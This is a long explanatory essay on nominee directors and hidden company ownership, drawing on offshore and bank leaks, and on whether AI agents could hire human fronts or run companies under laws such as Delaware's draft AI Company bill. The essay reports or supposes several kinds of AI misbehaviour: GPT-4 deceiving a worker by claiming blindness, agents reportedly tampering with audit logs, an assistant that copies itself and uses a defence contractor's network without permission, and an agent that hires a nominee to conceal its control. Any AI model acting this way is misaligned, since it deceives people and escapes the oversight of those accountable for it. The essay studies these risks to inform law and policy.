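Mossack Fonseca reported Sonnette to the British Virgin Islands authorities as suspicious in April 2016, the month the Panama Papers appeared. Panama later began investigating IMO over suspected economic mismanagement, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Belsat's *Panama authorities probing into activities of Putin’s close friend’s company* reports that a prosecutor asked for all the documents on IMO.

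A later leak of more than 1.3 million bank transactions and other documents revealed further dealings that benefited two companies associated with Roldugin, according to OCCRP's *Money for Nothing*. Bank records are a check on a law firm's files because they show whether money moved. Mossack Fonseca's files contain contracts for $185 million in loans to the network from companies owned by Arkady Rotenberg, Putin's old judo partner, and his son, but OCCRP couldn't tell from those files whether the companies had lent the money.

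A coincidence in bank records can also look like a connection. OCCRP's *Russia* (2016) uses bank records to show that Roldugin received money from an offshore company at about the time criminals were using it to steal from the Russian treasury. This connects him to the company, but doesn't prove that he received stolen money or knew about the theft.

### Eighty-six companies and one email domain

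Reporters had also linked Putin to a palace on the Black Sea and a villa north of St Petersburg, but Rotenberg said he owned the palace, and the villa belonged to the son of another old friend. In 2017, Sobesednik, a Russian weekly, noticed that several non-profit organisations founded by Putin's friends used the same email domain, LLCInvest. Meduza's *The ‘LLC Invest’ connection* (2022) and OCCRP's *Mysterious Group of Companies Tied to Bank Rossiya Unites Billions of Dollars* describe how reporters traced the domain to 86 companies and non-profits with assets worth at least $4.5 billion, including the palace and the villa.

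Reporters connected 24 of the 86 through email addresses in public records and 19 through IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. They added 34 parent companies and subsidiaries, and nine organisations that they linked through other research. Email and IP addresses were therefore the stated basis for including only half the group.

A shared domain would be weak evidence of common control if anyone could rent an address on it. An OCCRP reporter therefore posed as a customer and called Moskomsvyaz, the IT company that hosted the domain. An employee said the company did not take private clients. Moskomsvyaz is closely linked to Bank Rossiya, which also directly owned a few of the 86.

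Leaked email records from Moskomsvyaz were stronger evidence, because they showed people working for companies in which they had no recorded role. In 2015 a company called Unison bought a 14-metre yacht tender for €1.2 million. Two managers from a non-profit for promoting "Russian aviation traditions" organised its import and discussed how to lower the tax, although neither had a recorded connection to Unison.

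A separate leak came from a construction firm that built a villa known locally as "Putin's dacha". Three companies in the group owned land around the villa, and a non-profit for reviving marine traditions managed its construction.

This suggests that the same people managed at least some of the companies. OCCRP says it doesn't know whether the 86 companies form a kind of informal holding or only share technical infrastructure. The evidence that Putin benefits is weaker. For example, a business jet operated by one of the companies sometimes flew under a code that industry sources say is used for passengers with special state protection. Only Putin and seven other officials are entitled to that protection, but he can grant it to anyone.

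The reporters left out two other companies, Delta and Ena-Invest, because they had not found the companies' directors using LLCInvest addresses. The two had assets of almost $12 billion, so including them would have more than tripled the total.

Reporters emailed more than 100 LLCInvest addresses. An email tracker showed that people had opened dozens of the messages, but nobody answered the questions. The reporters reached five company representatives by telephone, and four hung up. The fifth, a director of four of the companies, said, "I only sign papers," and compared himself to the homeless people who are sometimes registered as directors. He didn't know who owned his companies and said he wouldn't know if they belonged to a larger group. The Kremlin replied that Putin "is not linked or affiliated in any way" with the assets, and Bank Rossiya did not respond.

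### What officials can demand

Officials can demand records that reporters can get only if someone leaks them. A court order could make Larch Freight's bank hand over the company's account forms, payment instructions and login records, which might lead to Marta's computer. A search of Tomas's phone might turn up her messages.

Prosecutors can also offer Tomas a lighter sentence if he explains who hired him. He would have a reason to exaggerate Marta's part and play down his own, so any papers he kept that protected him from her would be more useful than his word alone.

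Refusing to answer officials can also have consequences, as Khudainatov found in the *Amadea* case. Reporters could not impose any on Roldugin, who promised to talk to them in a few days and then did not answer their calls.

Official investigators can usually use their legal powers only in their own country. If Marta keeps her papers in another country, prosecutors may have to ask its authorities to collect them under a treaty. This can take a long time, and the other government may refuse. Journalists in different countries, by contrast, can share a leaked file in an afternoon.

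### What leaks leave out

A leak covers only the firms whose files somebody copied. In 2012 Sandalwood transferred dozens of loans to Ove Financial for $1 each or for nothing, and it shut down the following year. Ove banked in Luxembourg and used a Panamanian firm other than Mossack Fonseca, so anyone relying on Mossack Fonseca's files alone would have had trouble following the money after the transfer.

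Leaked files also don't include orders that people give in person. Dawisha said of Putin, "When you are the president of Russia you don't need a written contract." Investigators may still find a payment, a shareholder vote or the use of a house, but they have to infer the order behind it.

A newspaper can report that somebody may be a front man, but a prosecutor has to prove each part of an offence in court, where the accused can challenge where a document came from and what it means. ICIJ warns users of its offshore database that offshore companies have legitimate uses and that a listing does not imply improper conduct.

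### A leak from inside a bank

On 17 November 2026, journalists began publishing stories based on 15.6 million Deutsche Bank documents, according to The Insider's *Trove of leaked documents show Deutsche Bank served Russian companies after 2022* (2026). Dnews' *Deutsche Bank* reports that the files go back to the early 2010s and include about nine million emails. Malaysiakini's *Inside Deutsche Bank* calls them the largest cache of internal documents leaked to journalists from within a bank. Mossack Fonseca's files contained the papers that set up companies, whereas the Deutsche Bank files also include risk assessments and reports of suspicious transactions.

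Two whistleblowers gave the files to the journalists Josy Joseph, from India, and Khadija Sharife, from South Africa, who shared them with more than 230 others. Ogunlesi (2026) says in *The Leak* that no media group paid for the files. But the whistleblowers could receive a share of any penalty the bank pays to the US government because of their information. Because they have this financial interest, it matters that the journalists reviewed the records independently.

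A bank's suspicions are not proof either. Hindustan Times' *15 million leaked records put Deutsche Bank's dealings with Epstein* (2026) reports that an internal report on the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska listed unproven allegations of money laundering and links to organised crime, while another division of the bank defended him as a reputable businessman.

The leak also shows that a bank may withhold client data from prosecutors. Under a 2021 agreement, the US Justice Department could require Deutsche Bank to answer questions about sanctioned people and companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors asked for the names and balances of the bank's sanctioned Russian clients. Meduza's *Deutsche Bank moved wealthy Russian clients to Switzerland and Luxembourg* (2026) reports that the bank withheld some client data, saying secrecy rules barred it from disclosing customer data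 from Switzerland and Luxembourg. It had been moving major clients connected to Russia to those countries since 2018.

The bank also left out companies in which sanctioned clients held less than 50 per cent. It would have omitted a company like Viktor's copper firm unless it had worked out that his daughter's shares were really his. Prosecutors appear to have accepted the bank's answer.

Deutsche Bank said concentrating Russian clients in places such as Switzerland and Luxembourg was part of its wealth management model, and that these clients had passed all required checks. It also said the matters in the leaked files are many years old and that it discussed them with regulators where necessary, according to LB.ua's *У німецькому Deutsche Bank стався витік 15 млн внутрішніх документів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

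The whistleblowers have also given data to the Justice Department, FinCEN and the British tax authority, according to their lawyer. If that data includes the Swiss and Luxembourg records, American prosecutors may now have the material the bank said it could not give them.

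## Could an AI meet a presence requirement by hiring a nominee?

A nominee could take orders from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks through websites and other software. Investigators who look past a nominee expect to find a person. If the law requires a human director, the agent could try to hire one, as Marta hired Tomas. That would satisfy most presence requirements, because they apply to the person named on the form, regardless of who controls the company. Satisfying a bank that asks who owns the company would be much harder.

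### What a presence requirement tests

Suppose an AI agent, instead of Marta, runs Larch Freight. It finds customers, schedules the lorries and emails Tomas documents to sign. A presence requirement can have up to six parts, and Tomas can supply something for each.

| Part | What Tomas supplies | Whom the rule tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A living director | The named person |
| Identity | A passport and a matching face | The named person, though ownership rules may also ask for the controller |
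| Residence | A local home | The named person |
| Attendance | A visit to the bank | Whoever turns up |
| Signature | His name on the form | The named person, who may be signing a false statement about control |
| Liability | Someone to fine, sue or imprison | The named person first, and sometimes the controller |

A company satisfies Singapore's residence rule if one of its directors lives there, wherever the instructions come from. Li Xuan's mother-in-law met that rule for 108 companies without knowing what any of them did, and she would still have met it if software had been running them.

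Liability is what most often extends beyond the nominee. An English court can treat Marta as a shadow director if the board usually follows her instructions. But the definition covers only a "person", and an AI agent is not a person in law. The court would therefore have to look for a human or a company behind the agent.

### Knobel's shoe seller

In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Knobel imagines an AI agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. The agent starts selling shoes to find out whether people like them, and needs a company to do so. It might form one online with a false name and a fabricated passport image, buy a shelf company, or remotely hire a nominee to form a company in person. Knobel notes that hiring a nominee would involve at least one human, "even if only nominally".

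A few months earlier, he had suggested in Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) that registers could make applicants pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software, though he added that AI might at some point be able to solve these too. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 model got a hired worker to solve one by claiming to be blind. Solving a puzzle for someone is a much smaller service than lending them a legal identity, as a nominee would.

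Knobel's main proposal is to require every company to involve at least one human, who would be liable if no other human was involved or the only other one had a very remote connection to the company. Countries could require this person to live locally and to appear at a police station or a bank. They could also require a licensed professional to confirm that the person is human. The check would apply again whenever the company changed owners, so that an agent couldn't avoid it by buying a shelf company. He would suspend remote company formation until officials can confirm that a video is genuine.

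An in-person check should work well against invented directors, because they can't attend, but it would do little against a hired director who is willing to show up. The proposal gives the courts someone to punish, but it doesn't reveal who controls the company.

It also has drawbacks. EU law requires member states to offer online formation at least for private limited companies, so the EU would have to change that law first. A residence rule would enlarge the market for nominees, because honest foreign founders would hire local ones. And a check on changes of ownership would miss a change of control. If Marta gave an AI agent the logins to Larch Freight's bank account, nobody would have to visit a police station, because Tomas and Ines would still be on the register.

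Knobel argues that licensed professionals would take the check seriously because they have something to lose. But Zheng Jia, who recruited Er Beng Hwa and directed 384 companies himself, was a chartered accountant.

### People for hire

Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* describes software engineer Alexander Liteplo's website RentAHuman, where AI agents have been able to hire people since February 2026. An agent can search for people by location, skills and price, then instruct and pay them. The advertised tasks include attending meetings and signing or submitting documents, which is close to what a nominee does.

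The number of people who have found work through the site is much less clear. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports an early claim of 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers per agent. By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't measure verified people or completed jobs.

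The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated RentAHuman in the site's first weeks. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data and found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that no profile showed a completed booking. Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had said a bot called Memeothy hired them. They admitted that they had approached the bot themselves, and its slow replies suggested that a human was writing them. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and presents itself as a more honest alternative to RentAHuman, so its summary is weaker evidence than Die Zeit's own article would be.

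Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 tasks posted in February 2026, 99 of which came through channels built for software. One account posted 20 tasks a median of 28 seconds apart, which points to automation, though a person could have written the script. The researchers could not rule out human operators behind the agents.

The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. A nominee recruited this way could honestly but mistakenly tell a bank that she worked for a human client.

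Four of the tasks involved posing as another person or representing them professionally. The most explicit offered $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to a native English speaker who would attend job interviews and daily team meetings under somebody else's profile. Mehta and Deshkumar cite tasks of this kind, posted through the ordinary website, as evidence of abuse by humans. The six types of abuse they identify do not include acting as a company director.

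JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer, warns that an agent could divide a criminal job into harmless errands so that no worker sees the whole of it. A nominee's job would be harder to divide, because the law requires the same person to fill several parts of it. Different workers can collect the company's post and photograph its yard, but the director who passes the identity check must also live locally and answer for the company.

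### Who signed for Manfred?

The best-known claim that an AI has formed a company concerns an agent called Manfred. ClawBank, developer Justice Conder's financial service for AI agents, announced the company on 1 May 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred applied for a US tax number, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. Conder calls the result a "zero-human company". According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, he said it was the first case of its kind "to the company's knowledge".

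Accounts differ on whether a human signed. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers, says that nobody signed the founding documents. *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a post on the personal blog Rentier Digital, says that Conder signed as the company's guarantor and would answer for its debts. Neither source produces the documents or reports confirmation from the state registrar, the tax authority or the bank. It is therefore unclear who signed, or even whether ClawBank's account of the filing is accurate.

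According to BlockEden.xyz, the tax form requires a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who has ultimate effective control of the company. ClawBank has not said whom it named. BlockEden.xyz reasons that either the form named a human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or it contained a statement that the tax authority would consider false. The bank should also have asked for a human's identity documents, since Manfred has no passport or driving licence.

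The first possibility seems much more likely, and Conder is the obvious candidate. If he named himself, he may have been telling the truth, because the developer of an agent can normally change its instructions or switch it off. He would be Manfred's nominee only if he did what Manfred told him. On this reading, an AI filled in the forms for its developer but did not get round the presence requirement.

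Similar services openly keep a human in the process. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes completing an identity check on a phone, with a driving licence and a selfie, before an AI agent filed the papers for a Delaware company. Another Meow page, *The One-Prompt Business*, partly contradicts this account by saying that fully automated company formation "doesn't exist yet", but on both pages a human does the identity check.

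A listing on ClawHub, a site that hosts add-ons for AI agents, comes closer to a nominee arrangement. A human "sponsor", who has to be a US citizen or resident, becomes the legal owner of a Wyoming company and passes the identity check. An operating agreement then delegates authority to the agent. The sponsor's position looks like Ines's, except that the sponsor is supposed to oversee the business. ClawHub flags the listing as suspicious.

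None of these accounts describes an AI that hired a nominee to conceal its own control. ClawBank wanted as much publicity for Manfred as it could get. But the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a nominee who thought her employer was human would have nothing unusual to report.

### The question after the director's name

Hiring Tomas as director would not be enough, because somebody also has to own Larch Freight's shares, and an AI agent can't appear on the share register. According to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, an American bank asks for photo identification for each person who can sign on the account, and must also verify the identity of anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the company.

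Tomas could say he owns the shares, which would make him a straw owner. The bank might then ask how he paid for three lorries on what he earns from signing papers. If he said instead that he held the shares for a client he knew only by email, an honest provider would ask for the client's passport, and the agent would have to find or invent another human.

A careless clerk could still let the company through by entering Tomas as its senior manager, as he might for Marta.

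If the bank insisted on an owner, the agent would probably have to pay far more than the S$50 a year Er received per company, judging by the Vanuatu provider's price for a pretend owner. The agent would also have to trust that person with the money.

### How an AI differs from Marta

Most of the documents that protect a human principal would be useless to an AI, because it can't be the beneficiary of a declaration of trust, hold a power of attorney or sue a nominee who keeps the shares. A human or a company would have to hold those rights for it, and that holder could also betray it.

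This may matter less than it seems, because Marta can't comfortably sue either. Like many hidden principals, she relies on practical control instead, and a bank password works for anyone who has it. Boris Livshits, for example, moved money through American accounts with logins that Vadim Yermolenko had sent him.

An AI also can't meet its nominee in person. Many nominees obey because they are related to the principal or afraid of him, but an AI has no relatives and could frighten someone only by message, if at all. Some human principals, however, use nominees they have never met. "Judy" recruited N. M. Pranesh on Telegram with a story about watches, and he later deceived a service provider for her. A current language model could have written the messages described in that case.

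An AI's main advantage is the number of people it can write to. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A human recruiter would soon tire of pursuing hundreds of people this way.

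Paying them from a distance is also easy, but it leaves a trail. According to the JURIST commentary, RentAHuman settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so somebody needed an account to pay from. The News International had earlier reported that the site paid workers in cryptocurrency. Investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments too, though a wallet doesn't necessarily have a name attached to it.

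A human principal such as Marta could go to prison. Knobel points out that no prison exists for an AI agent, so the threat of punishment can deter only the people who build it, use it or work for it.

### Does hiring make the requirement empty?

If a company can satisfy the law with a director who knows nothing, the requirement looks like a small fee. Er was a director of 186 companies and understood none of them. An AI agent with access to money could pay S$50 as easily as Zheng did. This argument is hard to answer for the parts of a requirement that test only the named person. But it applies equally to human principals, who had already used nominees this way in the Singapore cases.

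The argument is weaker once something goes wrong, because a human director can refuse, talk to the police or be made to answer questions. Rogers held back over a bunch of flowers. Sim Chee Wei tried to take the fraud money for himself, which would have ruined the principal's plan without helping the victim. Er's recollection of what Zheng had told him became part of the case against Zheng. A nominee who worked for an AI could give investigators her messages and payment records, which might lead them to the account that paid for the agent.

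These risks grow with the number of recruits. Suppose each nominee has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police in a given year, and their decisions are independent. With 109 nominees, one for each of the companies that two Singapore recruits shared, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁹, or about 89 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and one report might expose only one company. Even so, an AI's talent for recruiting would probably be much less useful if each person could direct only a few companies, because controlling hundreds of companies would then require many nominees to keep quiet instead of one.

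The marketplaces where agents look for people could also reject some requests. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters on their 303 tasks, looking for signs such as mentions of impersonation or payment outside the platform. The filters flagged 52 tasks, only one of them wrongly. The filters would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after studying these ones and a careful poster could choose different words.

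Liability protects the public less than Knobel's proposal implies. If no other human can be found, a court may be able to punish only the nominee, and someone who accepted S$50 is unlikely to be able to repay a million dollars. The threat of prison might persuade a professional like Zheng to ask who his client is, but it can't influence someone who doesn't know she is a director or who believes the job is harmless.

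Knobel's in-person check would be more useful if the official didn't only look at the nominee's face but also asked who had offered him the job, whether he had ever met them, and who would control the bank account. Pranesh had rehearsed his answers and might have lied at a police station too. Er had been told that a local director only had to sign, so he would have had little reason to hide that he had never met the clients. The official could then have stopped the company before it had an account to receive stolen money.

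## Who would count as the owner of a company run by an AI?

Suppose the official discovers that Larch Freight takes its orders from an AI agent. The ownership form must still name a human, because beneficial ownership rules are meant to identify the natural person at the end of the chain. According to Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts*, most countries' definitions therefore exclude computer programs, although an AI might have effective control of a lawful company.

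In many automated companies, the owner is still in control. Knobel's article for the Tax Justice Network gives the example of a program that buys gold whenever the price falls below a set level, a decision its owner made in advance. The difficult case is a system that acts with "substantial autonomy", in ways that even its developers can't always predict or control. A founder with no technical knowledge who pays for such a system may have no influence over what the company does.

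### A complete form with the wrong name

Suppose Larch Freight is an American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. Ines is the only member, and she does whatever the agent tells her. At the first step of the three-step test, a bank clerk finds that she holds 100 per cent of the company and enters her name on the form. Her passport is genuine and the form is complete.

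If the clerk doubts that she is in charge, he moves to the second step and finds an AI agent, which he can't record as the owner. At the third step he finds Tomas, who signs whatever the agent sends him. The clerk could therefore end up recording either her or Tomas, though neither of them decides anything.

The correct name to enter depends on facts the form may not require. If Marta set up the agent and can change its instructions or switch it off, she controls the company, and the entry naming Ines is false, as it would be for any other front. If Ines could switch the agent off but never does, her name may be correct. To find out more, a clerk could ask who pays for the computers the agent runs on and who holds the passwords. If nobody can stop the agent, Knobel thinks the law may treat the founder's ownership as enough, which would at least make somebody answerable.

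### How a company could lose its last human

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows software to run a company that no human owns. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
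3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She gives up her membership, which leaves the company with no members.

The second step resembles existing practice, because business owners already agree to be paid by formulas that only software works out. The fourth step depends on state law. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) explains that a model statute behind more than twenty states' LLC laws dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. He reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

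The company could then own lorries, sign contracts and sue. The software could be simple, since the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to respond to any lawsuits.

Lauren Scholz's work suggests one objection, that an agreement to follow software in an open-ended way may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. Matt Scherer makes a more serious objection. He thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, even if the statute's wording allowed it, because legislators never intended this.

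Bayern doubts that anyone would have grounds to object to a company run by an AI. A woman who sold her house to one could hardly keep the money and demand the house back just because software had bought it. But an unpaid creditor would have a much better reason to go to court, and Bayern accepts that a state might try to dissolve the company.

Bayern also suggests ways to avoid leaving a company with no members. The founder could form two LLCs and make each a member of the other before she leaves both. Knobel describes a similar circle, but expects that the man who built it still manages the bank accounts and is therefore the beneficial owner. That test wouldn't identify the founder as the owner if she had really left. Bayern's simplest alternative is for one cooperative human to keep the formal power to change the agreement and not use it, which Ines could do.

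Bayern's argument concerns company law, so it doesn't help when a bank needs to identify a human owner. A company with no members might therefore lawfully own property but have trouble making payments.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's reading of the law in *Algorithmic Entities* and finds the results alarming. He argues that companies with no human controller would have their greatest advantage in crime, partly because nobody can arrest or imprison an algorithm. The algorithm could also trade under the company's name, so customers need not know they were dealing with software. His most extreme example is a business that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through shell companies.

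He doubts that governments could prevent this. States compete for the fees that companies pay, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. American states also don't know who controls the companies they register. This part of his warning still holds eight years later, because FinCEN no longer collects ownership information from companies formed in the United States.

The prediction about crime is less certain. LoPucki's evidence that software could soon run profitable businesses included software's victories at chess and Go, which are very different from running a haulage company. Today's agents can do much more, but a criminal who uses one has little reason to give up ownership and control of the profits. An ownerless criminal company would need a founder who didn't want the money, or an agent that was no longer under its owner's control.

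### What if nobody benefits?

Knobel's proposed solution also relies on people wanting the money. He would count any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends when identifying beneficial owners. Registers might have to collect not only passport details but also details of bank accounts, dividends and other payments.

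Suppose a man asks an AI agent to make money, and the agent forms a company called Larch Freight without telling him. He has no shares and gives no orders. If the company pays him 5,000 euros a month, he counts as its owner under the benefit test, but might not under a test of ownership and control.

If no human benefits, the new test identifies nobody either. The agent might spend all of Larch Freight's profit on more computing power. The drivers and the company that rents out the computers would be paid, but only for their services. If such payments counted, the garage that repairs the lorries would be a beneficial owner. The agent could also let the money build up, and an investigator then couldn't tell whether somebody planned to collect it in ten years.

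A registrar could refuse any company that named no beneficiary. But the agent could then pay Ines a small dividend, making her a beneficiary as well as the registered owner. The benefit test works best against a human who wants a large share of the profit, as most of the principals in the known cases did.

### Companies owned by humans and run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that it can be hard to tell which AI caused a harm. In its hypothetical example, a household assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist.

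One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and go to court. The law would require identifiable humans to own it, but AIs would run it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs. An action taken without the certificate would not legally be the company's. Someone harmed could trace the certificate to the A-corp and then to its owner. The owner might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

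Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. They use "thick" identity to mean a lasting AI actor that has consistent goals and that the law could influence directly. They expect A-corps to become such actors because AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal. A manager that gave power to AIs with different goals would risk losing both, and badly run A-corps would go out of business. The survivors would take care not to cause harm, because paying damages would leave them with less to spend on their goals. This is a prediction about companies that don't yet exist, and the threat of damages would do little to deter an A-corp with almost nothing to lose.

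The certificate would help more with the household's problem than with Larch Freight's. It could prove that Larch Freight ordered the diesel, and the register would show that Ines owned Larch Freight, but the certificate wouldn't show whether she held the company for Marta.

### What Delaware's draft would require

Delaware may soon try something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would have exactly one member. The bill's general rules would allow that member to be a human, but only Delaware companies and similar entities could apply to join the trial, or regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. AICs could not engage in banking.

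The draft would prevent an AIC from losing its last member in the way Bayern describes. An AIC with no member would dissolve, whatever its operating agreement said, and one AIC could not be the member of another. The member would choose the agent, could dissolve the company, and would have to swear that it could shut the agent down. Whoever controlled the member would therefore be the AIC's beneficial owner in the usual sense.

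| Duty | What the draft requires | What it reveals about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Cash at least equal to a minimum the Secretary of State sets, and assets greater than debts plus that minimum | That the member could raise the money |
| Disclosure | Before dealing with a business, the AIC gives the member's name, explains the liability protection and says when the test will end | The name of a company |
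| Records | The agent signs a record of everything it does, and officials can inspect it | Possibly who gave the agent instructions |
| Public certificate | The names of the AIC and its member, its purpose, and a statement that an AI agent runs it | The name of a company |

If Birch Finance LLC owned Larch Freight AIC, Larch's customers would learn only Birch's name. The certificate "may not include other information", so it could not name the people behind Birch. The committee that approves applications could ask who those people were, but the draft does not require it to, and the application would not be public.

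The draft is also unclear about how much the member could lose. Suppose the capital standard is 100,000 dollars and one of Larch Freight's lorries causes 2 million dollars of damage. Under the draft, an AIC's debts are its own and not the member's, with exceptions if, for example, the member used it for fraud. But the member must also add money whenever the AIC falls below the capital standard, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, that duty could make Birch pay the whole 2 million, leaving it little protection from the AIC's debts. A court would have to decide which rule prevailed.

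### Supporters and opponents

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in Fortune (2026) with John Nay, who heads the legal AI company Norm Ai. According to the law firm Fasken's commentary *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), supporters argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that a supervised trial would give regulators evidence and discourage them from moving offshore. In WHYY's local news report *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the state is trying to "define where exactly liability lands".

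The state also has a financial motive. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so Delaware would need a great many of them to increase its revenue much.

In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that he was concerned the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He asked for all the administration's documents on the policy by 9 November, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Meyer noted that an election was five days away and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Frank Burns, a Democrat in the state legislature,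 also objects to the liability protection, because he thinks it would encourage companies to use riskier models.

Fasken describes two further objections. The first is that an AI, unlike a human director, does not worry about its job or reputation. The second is that AI agents have reportedly manipulated audit logs in recent security incidents, so an AIC's signed records might be least reliable when investigators most needed them. At the end of November, the draft was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

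### Argentina's proposal

Weeks's *An AI for a CEO?* describes a June 2026 op-ed in which Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. Milei argued that nobody would use such agents without a limit on liability, and cited an American ruling that made members of a software-run organisation personally liable.

The three-step test would not identify anyone if a company had no shareholders and no human managers. But Weeks relies on the op-ed and cites no bill or decree. The op-ed doesn't establish whom Argentina would list on an ownership register or who would answer for the company in court.

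### Would fewer people lend their names?

An AIC would have no directors, so its owner wouldn't need to hire Tomas. But this would save little, because an ordinary Delaware LLC doesn't need a human director either. The AIC's member would still need an owner, and Ines could pose as that owner, as she does for Larch Freight.

A principal who wanted to hide would probably not apply, because the applicant has to disclose its key people's criminal convictions, let officials inspect its records and tell every business it deals with that it is part of a test. Marta could avoid these requirements by forming an ordinary LLC in Ines's name and giving an AI agent the passwords. Open legal status would mainly attract owners who didn't mind the state knowing who they were and wanted to know what they could lose.

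Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects those owners to get "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. An ordinary LLC already protects its members from most of its debts. The AIC would also protect its owner from the argument that the company was merely the owner's instrument, provided that it had enough capital when the harm occurred. In return, the owner would have to keep money in the company, where creditors could reach it. Whether this trade-off is good for the public depends largely on the minimum amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State.
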